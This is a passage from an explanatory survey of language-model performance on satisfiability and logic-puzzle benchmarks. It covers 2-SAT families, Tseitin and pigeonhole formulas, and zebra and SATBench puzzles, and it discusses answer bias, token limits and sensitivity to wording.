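| OLMo-3-32B | 98% | 88% | 65% | 52% | 22% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 65% | 40% | 45% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 93% | 57% | 40% | 26% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 83% | 42% | 3% | 0% | 33% | 27% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 48% |
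| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 18% | 12% | 20% | 88% | 0% |

The two Phi models' zeros don't show that they couldn't follow long chains, because Es-sebbani and colleagues counted truncated and unreadable responses as errors. They also limited the Phi models to 16,384 tokens, half the other models' limit. Across the whole test, 15% of Phi-4-reasoning's responses and 31% of the plus version's hit the limit, compared with less than 4% for every other model. On the cycles, the plus version's missing verdicts were at least as numerous as all the prompts at the three largest sizes.

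GPT-OSS never hit its token limit, so the limit can't explain its decline. In nearly all of its errors, it classified an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable. Checking the proposed assignments against the clauses would have exposed these errors.

Llama's result mostly reflects a bias toward "satisfiable", its answer for 88% of the cycles and at least 93% of the formulas in every satisfiable family. All formulas in a family have the same correct answer, so the scores don't control for this bias. Adding a satisfiable twin for each cycle would control for it, and the twins would be easy to make because deleting any clause from a cycle leaves a satisfiable formula.

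### Correct verdicts without a solution

On satisfiable formulas, the models often correctly answered "satisfiable" but gave an assignment that didn't satisfy the formula. The table compares how often the models gave correct verdicts and valid assignments at 50 clauses.

| Model | Equivalences: verdict / assignment | Backbone: verdict / assignment | Bridge: verdict / assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
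| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% / 8% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 83% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 98% / 8% | 100% / 77% | 100% / 62% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 77% / 2% | 98% / 85% | 93% / 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% / 0% | 98% / 72% | 98% / 13% |

The low scores on equivalences are surprising because these formulas require little inference. Once a free variable has a value, every variable that depends on it follows in one step, and no guess needs revising. But a formula with 50 clauses has 25 dependent variables, and a single wrong value invalidates the assignment. If a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all 25 right only 7% of the time. GPT-OSS's 8% is therefore compatible with fairly high accuracy on each variable, and is far above the one in 33 million expected from random guessing.

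A model that gives a correct verdict without a working assignment may not be guessing. It could detect that the equivalences form separate groups that can't contradict one another, soundly infer that a solution exists, and then make a mistake when writing it down. The verdicts alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a habit of answering "satisfiable".

The bridge family has a different weakness. Giving every variable the sign it appears with satisfies every clause except possibly the one that links the two groups, and changing one value then fixes that clause. A valid assignment therefore shows that the model noticed one exceptional clause, but not that it searched. GPT-OSS found valid assignments for 53% of formulas with 100 clauses and 23% of those with 200.

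Newer models show a similar gap on harder problems. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 combinatorial problems, 69% of them satisfiable. GPT-5.5 got 79% of the verdicts right but only 67% of the full answers, which had to include a valid solution where one existed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended reasoning, got 72% and 19%. These scores are probably lower than they would be on an unfiltered set, because the test included only problems that at least one leading model had failed.

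When Pati and colleagues let the models run Python programs with SAT solvers available, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave correct full answers to 71% of the problems. It could evidently express many of the problems correctly as programs, even though it couldn't find the solutions without tools.

### The split that was hardest when balanced

A contradiction cycle consists of two routes, one from a variable to its negation and one back. At 75 clauses, Es-sebbani and colleagues found that models did worst when the two routes were about equally long. They had expected lopsided cycles to be the hardest, because one route is then very long. They suggest that a lopsided cycle has one short route that is easy to find, while a balanced one forces the model to track long routes in both directions.

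If the length of the longest chain limited the models, balanced cycles should have been easier than lopsided ones. The model must use the same total number of clauses in both, but a balanced cycle of 75 clauses has two routes of about 37 arrows, while the most lopsided one has a route of 74. The effect of the split is weak evidence, because it was statistically significant only at 75 clauses, where the researchers compared seven splits, and it was not consistent across sizes.

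The results on equivalences also don't fit a simple depth limit. With the number of clauses fixed, models did worse when there were more free variables. Each free variable then has fewer others depending on it, so there is less to propagate, but the model has more separate groups to keep track of.

### Changing the presentation but not the answer

Es-sebbani and colleagues also changed the presentation of their formulas in four ways that left the verdict the same. They ran these tests mostly on Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and the two Phi models.

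Shuffling the clauses affected accuracy in every family the researchers tested, with the smallest effect on contradiction cycles. It lowered accuracy on backbone formulas but raised it on equivalences. The researchers think neighbouring clauses can suggest misleading local patterns, which shuffling breaks up. Moving only the linking clause in a bridge formula did not significantly change accuracy, perhaps because models often restate the clauses as an unordered set before they start solving.

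**Irrelevant clauses.** The researchers added clauses about new variables that had no connection to the rest of the formula. For example, they compared formulas of 75 clauses with the same kind of formula plus 25 irrelevant clauses. Adding these clauses significantly lowered accuracy in the three satisfiable families but not on contradiction cycles. In the satisfiable families, the models also had more to do, because a valid assignment had to satisfy the added clauses too. On the cycles, the added clauses were only a distraction, and the models seem to have coped with them.

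If part of a formula is a renamed copy of another part, a model that recognises this can solve the original and translate the solution. When the researchers added a renamed copy of 50 backbone clauses to make 100, the models did about as badly as on 100 distinct clauses, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned the repetition.

The size of that drop differs between models. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS gave valid assignments for an average of 88% of backbone formulas with 50 clauses and 78% of those with 100, as we would expect if a 100-clause formula were two independent 50-clause problems. The Phi models fell from 83% to 23%, far below the 68% that the same calculation predicts. Their token limit may explain much of the difference.

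**Narrative wording.** The six fixed wordings gave similar results. But when a language model rewrote each clause as a short passage in a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy dropped by about 25 percentage points, and detective stories were the hardest.

Some of these stories may have changed the logic. An automatic check confirmed that each passage mentioned the right two characters or objects and described each in the right state. It didn't check whether the passage said that at least one of the two statements was true, rather than both or exactly one. If 1% of passages got this wrong, about 40% of 50-clause formulas would have at least one faulty passage. The researchers say that models can recover the clauses from the stories when asked to, which suggests that most passages were sound.

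### A shortcut or a cost of reading

In a talk at ICML in July 2026, Es-Sebbani and colleagues argued that failure on 2-SAT shows "a reasoning gap, not a search gap", because fast algorithms can solve 2-SAT. These formulas need very little search, but a model with a sound method can still fail by misreading the problem or losing track of values, as in path-finding.

Performance dropped sharply on stories but not between fixed wordings, which suggests that extracting the clauses was a major difficulty. It is harder to explain this way why shuffling equivalences improved performance, since shuffling separates the two clauses that define each equivalence and should make them harder to match. The improvement suggests that the models' method depended on the layout, though not that they ignored the constraints.

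To separate the explanations, an experimenter could have the model rewrite the story as a list of clauses, check the list, and then ask the model to solve the formula. If accuracy recovered, the original drop came from reading the story. Hazra and colleagues did something similar with their menu puzzles when they passed GPT-4 Turbo's translations to a solver and got nearly perfect results.

Models are also sensitive to presentation on much simpler tasks. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them in the form "Bob is behind Amy" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9 points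 and GPT-5's, at its minimal reasoning setting, by another 11.

A model can answer these questions from a single statement, because the person at the front is never behind anyone. Rewording might therefore have caused that loss by breaking a shortcut that relies on a particular phrase, or just by making the statements harder to read.

More reasoning nearly removed the inconsistency. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both wordings 79% of the time with no written reasoning and 99% of the time at high effort, on lists of up to 1,024 people. A fixed shortcut wouldn't benefit from extra tokens, so the model must have used them to check its reading or to replace the shortcut with inference.

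Token limits can also make a model look sensitive to wording. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B up to 24,000 tokens per question. When they counted unfinished answers as wrong, the model scored 87% on the original wording and 79% on the reworded version. Among finished answers, it scored 100% and 99.6%, so almost the whole difference came from answers that ran out of tokens. Token limits may also explain some of the effects of order, irrelevant clauses and duplication on 2-SAT. The two Phi models made up half the group in those tests, and any change that made them write more would have pushed more of their answers over the limit.

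## Formulas of equal density and unequal proof length

The contradictions built into the 2-SAT formulas vary in length, but finding them takes almost no search. Random 3-SAT formulas vary in how much search they need, but the experimenter controls this by changing the clause density, which a model can easily estimate. If a model's accuracy dips near the threshold, the cause could therefore be either the extra search or the density itself.

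Grading formulas by their expected number of solutions doesn't separate easy formulas from hard ones of the same size. *SATURN* (2025), which uses SAT problems to train language models, uses this grade because it argues that solver-like transitions are hardly observable when a person or a language model works through a formula step by step. The expected number of solutions depends only on the number of variables, the number of clauses and the length of the clauses, so two formulas that match on all three get the same grade even if one takes a solver fifty times as much work.

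To separate the effects of density from those of search, an experimenter needs formulas with the same density whose shortest resolution proofs differ greatly in length. Mathematicians who study proof length have known of such formulas for decades.

### Parity constraints on a graph

Grigori Tseitin introduced one such type in the 1960s. *Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) defines a Tseitin formula as a set of parity constraints, one for each node of a graph. Each link is a variable, and each node has a charge of 0 or 1. The number of true links at a node must be odd if its charge is 1 and even if its charge is 0.

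Take a triangle with links x, y and z. Give charge 1 to the node where x and y meet, and charge 0 to the other two nodes:

x ⊕ y = 1  
y ⊕ z = 0  
x ⊕ z = 0  
sum: 0 = 1

Every link joins two nodes, so its variable appears in two equations and cancels when we add all the equations. The left side of the sum is then 0, and the right side is the total charge. If the graph is connected, the formula is satisfiable exactly when the total charge is even, so changing the charge of any one node reverses the answer. Dropping any one equation from an unsatisfiable formula leaves the others satisfiable, so a proof of unsatisfiability has to use every node's equation.

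To turn the equations into a SAT formula, we write each one as clauses. A node with three links and charge 1 becomes

(x ∨ y ∨ z) (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z)

If each of the V nodes has three links, the formula has 1.5V variables and 4V clauses, so its density is 8/3, or about 2.67, however the links are arranged. An experimenter can therefore change the length of the shortest proof by rewiring the graph, without changing the density.

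### Ladders and expanders

A ladder graph has two long rails joined by rungs. We can refute its formula from one end to the other. If we add the equations for the nodes on the first few rungs, every link between those nodes cancels. Only the two rail links that lead onward remain, in an equation such as a ⊕ b = 1, which takes two clauses. Combining those two clauses with the clauses for the next rung gives a similar equation for the next two rail links. Each rung takes about the same number of resolution steps, so the proof grows in proportion to the length of the ladder.

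An expander is a graph in which the number of links between any group of up to half the nodes and the rest is at least proportional to the group's size. Working through an expander in the same way leaves an equation with many variables. A parity equation with k variables takes 2^(k−1) clauses, which is 512 for ten variables and about 524,000 for twenty.

That rules out only one way of writing the proof. To cover every resolution proof, mathematicians use a measure that *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) defines for any clause C. It is the number of nodes v for which some assignment makes C false and violates only the constraint at v.

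1. A clause from the original formula has a measure of 1, because making it false violates the constraint at its own node. The empty clause at the end of the proof has a measure of V.
2. When resolution combines two clauses, the measure of the result is at most the sum of theirs. The first clause in the proof with a measure of at least V/3 therefore has a measure below 2V/3.
3. That clause must contain every link between a counted node and an uncounted one. To see why, take an assignment that makes the clause false and violates only the counted node. Reversing the value of the link fixes that node and violates the uncounted one instead. The clause must now be true, or the second node would have counted too, so the clause contains the link's variable.

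In an expander, the number of such links is proportional to V, so every resolution proof contains a very long clause. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved in 2001 that a formula with a short resolution proof also has a proof without very long clauses. Expander formulas therefore need resolution proofs whose length grows exponentially with V. The argument doesn't apply to ladders, because only two links lead out of the first few rungs.

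De Colnet and Mengel found that if the number of links per node is bounded, regular resolution proofs have polynomial length exactly when the graph's treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of nodes. Regular resolution is a restricted form of resolution that corresponds to DPLL-style search. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and it equals 2 for a ladder of any length.

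These limits apply only to resolution. As *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) notes, some other proof systems refute Tseitin formulas easily on any graph. Gaussian elimination, for example, just adds up the equations. A reader who recognises the pattern can get the charges from the signs, because the clauses for a charge-1 node have an even number of negations and those for a charge-0 node have an odd number. A model that did this would reach the right verdict as easily on an expander as on a ladder, using a sound method without search.

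### Pigeonhole formulas

Pigeonhole formulas also have exponentially long resolution proofs. They describe an attempt to put n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two sharing a hole. Each variable represents whether a particular pigeon is in a particular hole. Each pigeon has a clause requiring it to be in at least one hole, and each pair of pigeons has a clause for every hole that forbids them from sharing it. With four pigeons and three holes, the formula has 12 variables and 22 clauses.

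The usual argument for the pigeonhole principle reduces the problem of n pigeons and n − 1 holes to one of n − 1 pigeons and n − 2 holes, and so on. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) explains that this counting argument is awkward to express in clauses and that any resolution proof must at some point use extremely long clauses. When Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, asked ChatGPT-5 for a resolution proof of a formula with only three holes, it made 74 sound steps and then stated a contradiction it hadn't derived.

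### Comparisons at a fixed clause count

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, tested language models on Tseitin formulas with the same number of clauses but different graphs. Some families were still much harder for the models than others. They also found that overall accuracy often hid a model's strong preference for one of the two answers.

The differences may not come from proof length, because a fixed clause count leaves much else free to vary. A node with d links needs 2^(d−1) clauses of d literals each, so graphs with different numbers of links per node can produce very different formulas from the same 64 clauses:

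| Links per node | Nodes | Variables | Density | Literals in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 2 | 128 |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | 2.67 | 192 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 256 |

Verma (2026) reports in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* that the number of variables, the input length and the clause length all varied between Jiang and Cai's families. Jiang and Cai also compared whole families, and left for future work whether solver effort predicts a model's errors on individual formulas.

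### Verma's matched graphs

Verma addressed that question in July 2026 with more closely matched formulas. In the expander formulas every node has three links, and in the ladder formulas every node does except the four corners, which have two. The densities are therefore nearly equal, and no clause has more than three literals. With 16 nodes, an expander formula has 24 variables and 64 clauses, and a ladder formula has 22 variables and 56 clauses. Having fewer clauses, a few of them shorter, should make the ladder formula slightly easier, so these differences can't hide an effect of proof length.

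Verma measured solver effort by counting conflicts in Glucose, a clause-learning solver. The table gives the median number of conflicts for unsatisfiable formulas of about the same size.

| Variables (approximate) | Expander | Ladder | Random, density 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 11 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 16.5 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 25.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 43.5 |

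At about 60 variables, the expanders caused on average 51 times as many conflicts as the ladders. Five other solvers also found the expanders much harder at the larger sizes. The random formulas were the easiest for Glucose, although their density is more than twice as high.

Each model then received 243 formulas, written as lists of clauses. Three were pigeonhole formulas, and the other 240 came from four families, with 60 from each. The model had to answer only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and a response without a verdict counted as wrong. The three models in the main results, released between December 2024 and December 2025, are not reasoning models.

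| Family | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Expander | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole (3 formulas) | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Ladder minus expander, in points | +20 | −32 | +17 |

If longer proofs made formulas harder for models, all three should have done better on ladders, but Llama 4 did much worse on them. Averaged over the three models, the gap was +1.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. The kind of graph did seem to affect individual models' performance, but the average is small because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

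Solver conflicts didn't predict errors on individual formulas either. Among unsatisfiable formulas, models were slightly more likely to be right when Glucose met more conflicts (a correlation of +0.15). If the models were searching, the correlation should be negative. Much of the positive correlation probably comes from the random unsatisfiable formulas, which were easy for Glucose but which the models almost always got wrong.

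The results on those formulas are also evidence that Llama 4 wasn't using a simple density rule. A model that treated a long list of clauses as a sign of unsatisfiability would have done well on them, but Llama 4 called all the random formulas satisfiable, whatever their density.

### How much the result rules out

Verma's design isolates proof length better than Jiang and Cai's, but the test was less severe than the 51-fold difference suggests. The models were tested only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, and up to 24 variables, expanders caused only three or four times as many conflicts as ladders. With 60 formulas per family, each model's gap also has a margin of error of up to 18 points, so the test could easily miss a modest effect of proof length.

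Another problem is that all the Tseitin formulas were unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is just how often it answered "unsatisfiable". Llama 3.3 has a strong bias towards answering "satisfiable", which Es-sebbani and colleagues also found on 2-SAT. A gap in accuracy between ladders and expanders may therefore show only that one kind of formula makes a model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable", regardless of the correct answer. Testing satisfiable versions of the same formulas would separate this bias from ability. They would be easy to make, since changing one node's charge makes the formula satisfiable and leaves the graph unchanged.

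Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Mistral gave no verdict on 29% of all formulas and 58% of the random satisfiable ones, which explains its low score there. Verma left a fourth model, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, out of the main results because it gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas. Including it would have changed the overall gap only slightly, to +2.5 points.

Jiang and Cai may still be right that some graph families are harder than others, since Verma also found a difference of 17 to 32 points between two families in each model. But Verma's results make it unlikely that proof length alone explains such differences in models like these, because longer proofs would have to help two of the models and hurt the third.

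### Renaming the variables

The models succeeded on pigeonhole formulas even though these need long resolution proofs. Verma checked this result with five such formulas, from three holes to seven. Each appeared once in its standard form and in 15 versions with the variables renamed and the clauses and literals shuffled. These changes don't affect the answer, the density or the length of the shortest proof.

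Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions right but only about 7% of the scrambled ones, and its score fell by at least 87 points on every formula. The formulas' logical structure can't explain the drop, because scrambling didn't change it. Llama 3.3 probably succeeded on the standard versions by recognising the usual way of writing out a textbook problem. Llama 4 got none of the standard versions right and about 7% of the scrambled ones.

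Verma also tried satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 misclassified 19% of them as unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. This is consistent with the model reacting to the pigeonhole pattern, but it still classified most of the lookalikes correctly. For Llama 4, the difference was only two percentage points.

### Token use and solver effort

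A model that searches should write more when a formula needs more search, even if its answer is wrong. Verma compared the number of tokens models wrote with the number of conflicts in Glucose. The two Llama models wrote no more on expanders than on ladders. Llama 3.3's medians were 555 tokens for expanders and 557 for ladders, and Llama 4's were 1,222.5 and 1,387. Mistral showed no significant difference.

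Llama 3.3's answers are too short to contain a written search like Glucose's. Glucose met a median of 68.5 conflicts on expanders with 18 variables, which would leave the model about eight tokens for each, and copying out one three-literal clause could take all eight. Llama 3.3 can't have written out that many conflicts, so there is little reason to expect its accuracy to vary with the number Glucose meets.

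The reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra had more room to search, and Verma tested it twice:

| Token limit | Formulas | Median on expanders | Median on ladders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | The original set | 8,385 | 9,998 |
| 32,768 | New, larger formulas | 19,976 | 17,889 |

With the lower limit, Nemotron wrote more on ladders, the opposite of what would be expected if it wrote more when a formula required more search. With the higher limit, it wrote more on expanders, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both comparisons exclude answers that reached the limit. Among the original expander formulas, Nemotron wrote more on those where Glucose met more conflicts, but this link disappeared once Verma controlled for formula length.

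Nemotron wrote its longest answers on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose. Under the lower token limit, every answer that contained a verdict had used the whole budget, and accuracy was about 4%. DeepSeek-R1 also kept writing at high densities, where solvers need less work. Input length may be part of the reason. With 30 variables, a random formula at density 6 has 180 clauses and an expander formula has 80. A clause-learning solver quickly finds a contradiction among 180 clauses because it checks them all after each guess, whereas a language model has to find the relevant ones in a long list.

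### Why a solver's difficulty may not carry over

Proof length shouldn't affect how hard a formula is for a model that doesn't search. Llama 3.3's short answers and its failure on renamed pigeonhole formulas suggest that it didn't search. Nemotron may have searched, or it may have recognized the parity pattern and added up the charges, which takes about as long on an expander as on a ladder. Verma didn't publish the models' responses, so other researchers can't check them for the parity argument.

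A model may also search but make other errors that hide the effect of proof length. Suppose it has to refute 33 branches on a ladder and 113 on an expander (the medians for Glucose at about 24 variables), and that one error ruins the search.

| Chance of an error per branch | Ladder searches without error | Expander searches without error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 89% |
| 1% | 72% | 32% |
| 10% | 3% | Practically 0 |

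Only the middle row gives a gap large enough to detect reliably with 60 formulas per family. A model that makes very few search errors would do well on both kinds of formula, and one that makes many would fail on both.

Skipping branches can't make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable, so a model that skips them would be equally accurate whether the full proof is short or long. A better test would require the model to write proofs for matched ladders and expanders.

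### Models that have to write the proof

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked for proofs but didn't compare matched graphs. They tested 24 models on 300 problems from eight families, including Tseitin and pigeonhole problems, and a program checked every step. Gemini 3.1 proved 72%, GPT-5.2 53% and Claude Opus 4.5 44%.

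The leading models did well on problems solvable by following a chain of implications. They did much worse on Tseitin problems, a variant of pigeonhole problems, and problems with hidden limits on how many variables can be true. Problem size doesn't explain the difference, since some of the easier families had larger problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that these families are hard for models for much the same reason they are hard for resolution. The contradiction appears only when many constraints are combined.

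Very long proofs can't be the whole explanation. In a companion test that used largely the same problems, an automated prover had found proofs of at most 150 steps for every problem outside one family, which was neither Tseitin nor pigeonhole. The proof language also lets a model draw any conclusion that follows from up to five earlier formulas, so for a Tseitin problem with three links per node, a model could in principle turn each node's clauses into a parity equation in one step and add it to a running total in another. The models seem to have had trouble finding such an argument, although Gemini 3.1 recognised more than a dozen of the graph-colouring problems from their clauses alone and then reasoned about the colours.

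Many of the proofs also contained elementary mistakes. GPT-5.2, for example, inferred A15 from (A16 ∨ A15). Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one faulty step from each failed proof with a logical error and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. All nine leading models they tested rejected every faulty step of their own.

These mistakes were concentrated in a minority of proofs. Gemini 3.1 made an estimated 1,046 logical errors in 61 of its 300 proofs, an average of about 17 in each of the 61. The errors would have been spread more evenly if every step carried the same small risk. One bad step may lead to others, but the clustering also suggests that the model wrote invalid steps mainly when it hadn't found a valid argument.

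## Logic-grid and pencil puzzles

Many models answer "satisfiable" to almost any formula, which distorts their scores on tests that ask for a verdict. Logic-grid and pencil puzzles avoid this problem because a well-made puzzle has exactly one solution, which the solver has to write out in full.

### A small zebra puzzle

A logic-grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, describes a row of houses and asks who lives in each one, what they drink, and so on. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses. The residents are Arnold, Eric and Peter, the drinks are milk, tea and water, and the hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. Each name, drink and hobby belongs to one house. There are six clues:

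1. Arnold doesn't live in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer doesn't live in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker doesn't live in house 2.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so can't live in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so Eric lives in house 3 and the cook in house 2. Arnold must then be in house 2 with the water, which leaves Peter in house 1 with the tea. The photographer can't be in house 1 and isn't the cook, so Eric is the photographer and Peter the gardener. Propagation alone solves this puzzle, but larger grids with vaguer clues can require guesses.

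Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 such puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes. Their program picks a random solution, lists the clues that are true of it, and deletes clues at random as long as only one solution remains possible.

### Arrangements and conflicts

They graded each puzzle in two ways. The first grade is the number of possible arrangements, ignoring the clues. With N houses, the values of one attribute can go in N! different orders, so a puzzle with M attributes has (N!)^M arrangements. That is 216 for the example and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses and six attributes. The second grade is the number of conflicts the Z3 solver encounters, averaged over 32 runs.

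The table shows the share of puzzles that models from 2024 and January 2025 solved completely. For o1, Lin and colleagues took the best of three runs.

| Model | Under 10³ arrangements | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
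| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

As conflicts increased, accuracy fell in much the same way. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10 million arrangements or caused more than 20 conflicts.

Lin and colleagues don't test whether the number of arrangements or the number of conflicts predicts failure better. The two are hard to separate because larger grids have more arrangements and tend to cause more conflicts. Their data could show whether conflicts matter in their own right, because all 40 puzzles of a given size have the same number of arrangements. If conflicts do matter, models should fail more often on the puzzles of that size with more conflicts.

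In principle, conflicts should be a better measure of difficulty than the number of arrangements, which ignores the clues. A six-by-six puzzle whose clues state where everything goes has as many arrangements as one that takes a long search. Results from *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), a similar test in several languages, also suggest that the number of arrangements misses much of what makes a puzzle hard. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 73% of puzzles with five houses and three attributes but only 42% of those with four houses and five attributes, which have less than five times as many arrangements.

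Neither grade accounts for the effect of irrelevant clues. When *MultiZebraLogic* added five of them to puzzles with four houses and five attributes, o3-mini's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of 7. The extra clues give the model more to read and more chances to reason from information that doesn't help, but they don't change the number of arrangements or the reasoning needed to reach the solution.

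### Bigger models, more attempts and longer reasoning

Making a model larger helped mostly on small puzzles. The 405-billion-parameter Llama solved twice as many of the smallest puzzles as the 8-billion-parameter version, but both scored close to zero on puzzles with more than a million possible arrangements.

Lin and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 128 attempts at each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 31.7% to 69.1%. Guessing explains part of the gain on the smallest puzzles, where 128 random arrangements would include the solution about 81% of the time. On puzzles with 10³ to 10⁶ arrangements, random guesses would solve about 2%, but GPT-4o solved 92.9%.

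The gain was smaller on large puzzles. GPT-4o solved 2.5% of puzzles with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ arrangements on a single try and 49% in 128 tries. If it had the same 2.5% chance of solving each puzzle on every try, it would have solved 96% of them in 128 tries. It must therefore have had almost no chance of solving many of these puzzles, even with repeated tries.

These scores also require someone who already knows the solution to pick out the right attempt. When Lin and colleagues instead combined the attempts by majority vote, GPT-4o reached only 38.0%, and going from 32 attempts to 128 didn't help. Asking the model to check its answer for mistakes raised its score to 33.0%, and asking again lowered it to 32.1%.

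Training models to reason at length made far more difference. On average, o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, compared with about 540 reasoning tokens for GPT-4o. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview used roughly 400 tokens per conflict, and its output levelled off above 30 conflicts. We would expect this pattern from a model that searches up to some limit, but it doesn't prove that the model searches. Puzzles with more conflicts usually have more cells to fill and more clues to read, which would also make the reasoning longer.

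OpenAI doesn't show o1's full reasoning, and the steps it does show don't reliably indicate how the model reached its answer. In one case, the model ruled out houses 1, 4 and 5 for Bob and concluded that he lived in house 3, without mentioning house 2. The conclusion was correct, so the model had either eliminated house 2 in its hidden reasoning or guessed.

Lin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time might have inherent limits on such puzzles, but later scores are higher. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3-mini at high effort led the official ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026 with 91.7%. Even if it solved every puzzle in the three easier groups, it must have solved at least 58% of those with more than 10¹⁰ arrangements, whereas o1 solved 42.5%. Since o3-mini dates from January 2025, the leaderboard probably understates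 what current models can do.

### Formulas told as stories

The story puzzles in *SATBench* test whether a model can recognise that a puzzle has no solution. Zebra puzzles can't test this because they always have a solution. GPT-4o wrote the *SATBench* stories from SAT formulas. In one, three musicians each decide whether to play jazz, rock, both or neither, and each clause of the formula becomes a condition on their choices. Easy puzzles have 4 to 19 conditions and hard ones have 31 to 50.

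| Model | Satisfiable, easy | Satisfiable, hard | Unsatisfiable, easy | Unsatisfiable, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 81.1% | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.4% | 82.5% | 93.8% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 71.4% | 98.2% | 83.6% |
| o4-mini | 97.0% | 91.1% | 98.2% | 65.0% |

*SATBench* suggests that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because the solver has to rule out every assignment. If that were the main reason, every model should do worse on them, but on the hard puzzles DeepSeek-R1 did better on the unsatisfiable ones. The difference in accuracy between satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles seems to depend more on which answer a model tends to give when it is unsure.

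The hard puzzles may not need much search either. On average, a puzzle has about 36 variables and 21 conditions. With so few conditions per variable, the unsatisfiable puzzles probably contain a contradiction among only a few conditions. Adding conditions would then make the contradiction harder to find in the text, but proving it would take no more inference steps.

GPT-4o also judged whether each model's explanation supported its verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83% of the satisfiable puzzles correctly but gave a working assignment for only 46%. For o4-mini, the figures were 95% and 73%. Models showed a similar gap between verdicts and assignments on 2-SAT. The assignment percentages may be slightly too low, because the judge sometimes missed part of an assignment and marked a sound explanation as wrong.

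Zhao and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by presenting the same formulas in four ways: in logical notation, in the compact number format used by SAT solvers, as a story about who is happy with which cookies, and as a story about who is unhappy. The table gives the share of 140 satisfiable formulas, with 3 to 16 variables, for which each model found a satisfying assignment.

| Model | Logical notation | Solver format | "Happy" story | "Unhappy" story |
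|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86% | 87% | 90% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 67% | 57% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 85% | 75% | 39% | 50% |

Every column requires the same search, so deeper inference can't explain QwQ-32B's fall from 85% to 39%. The model must have trouble reading the story or use a method that works only in familiar notation.

A training experiment points to the method. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on formulas in logical notation. The model improved on that format, even on formulas larger than any it had trained on, but barely improved on the solver format, which contains the same clauses without any story. There it tended to write long but faulty reasoning.

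### Giving the search to a solver

Skaisgiris and colleagues separated reading from search on zebra puzzles. They had small open models translate each clue into a standard form and passed the result to an exact solver, which did all the searching. They compared this setup with the same models solving the puzzles alone.

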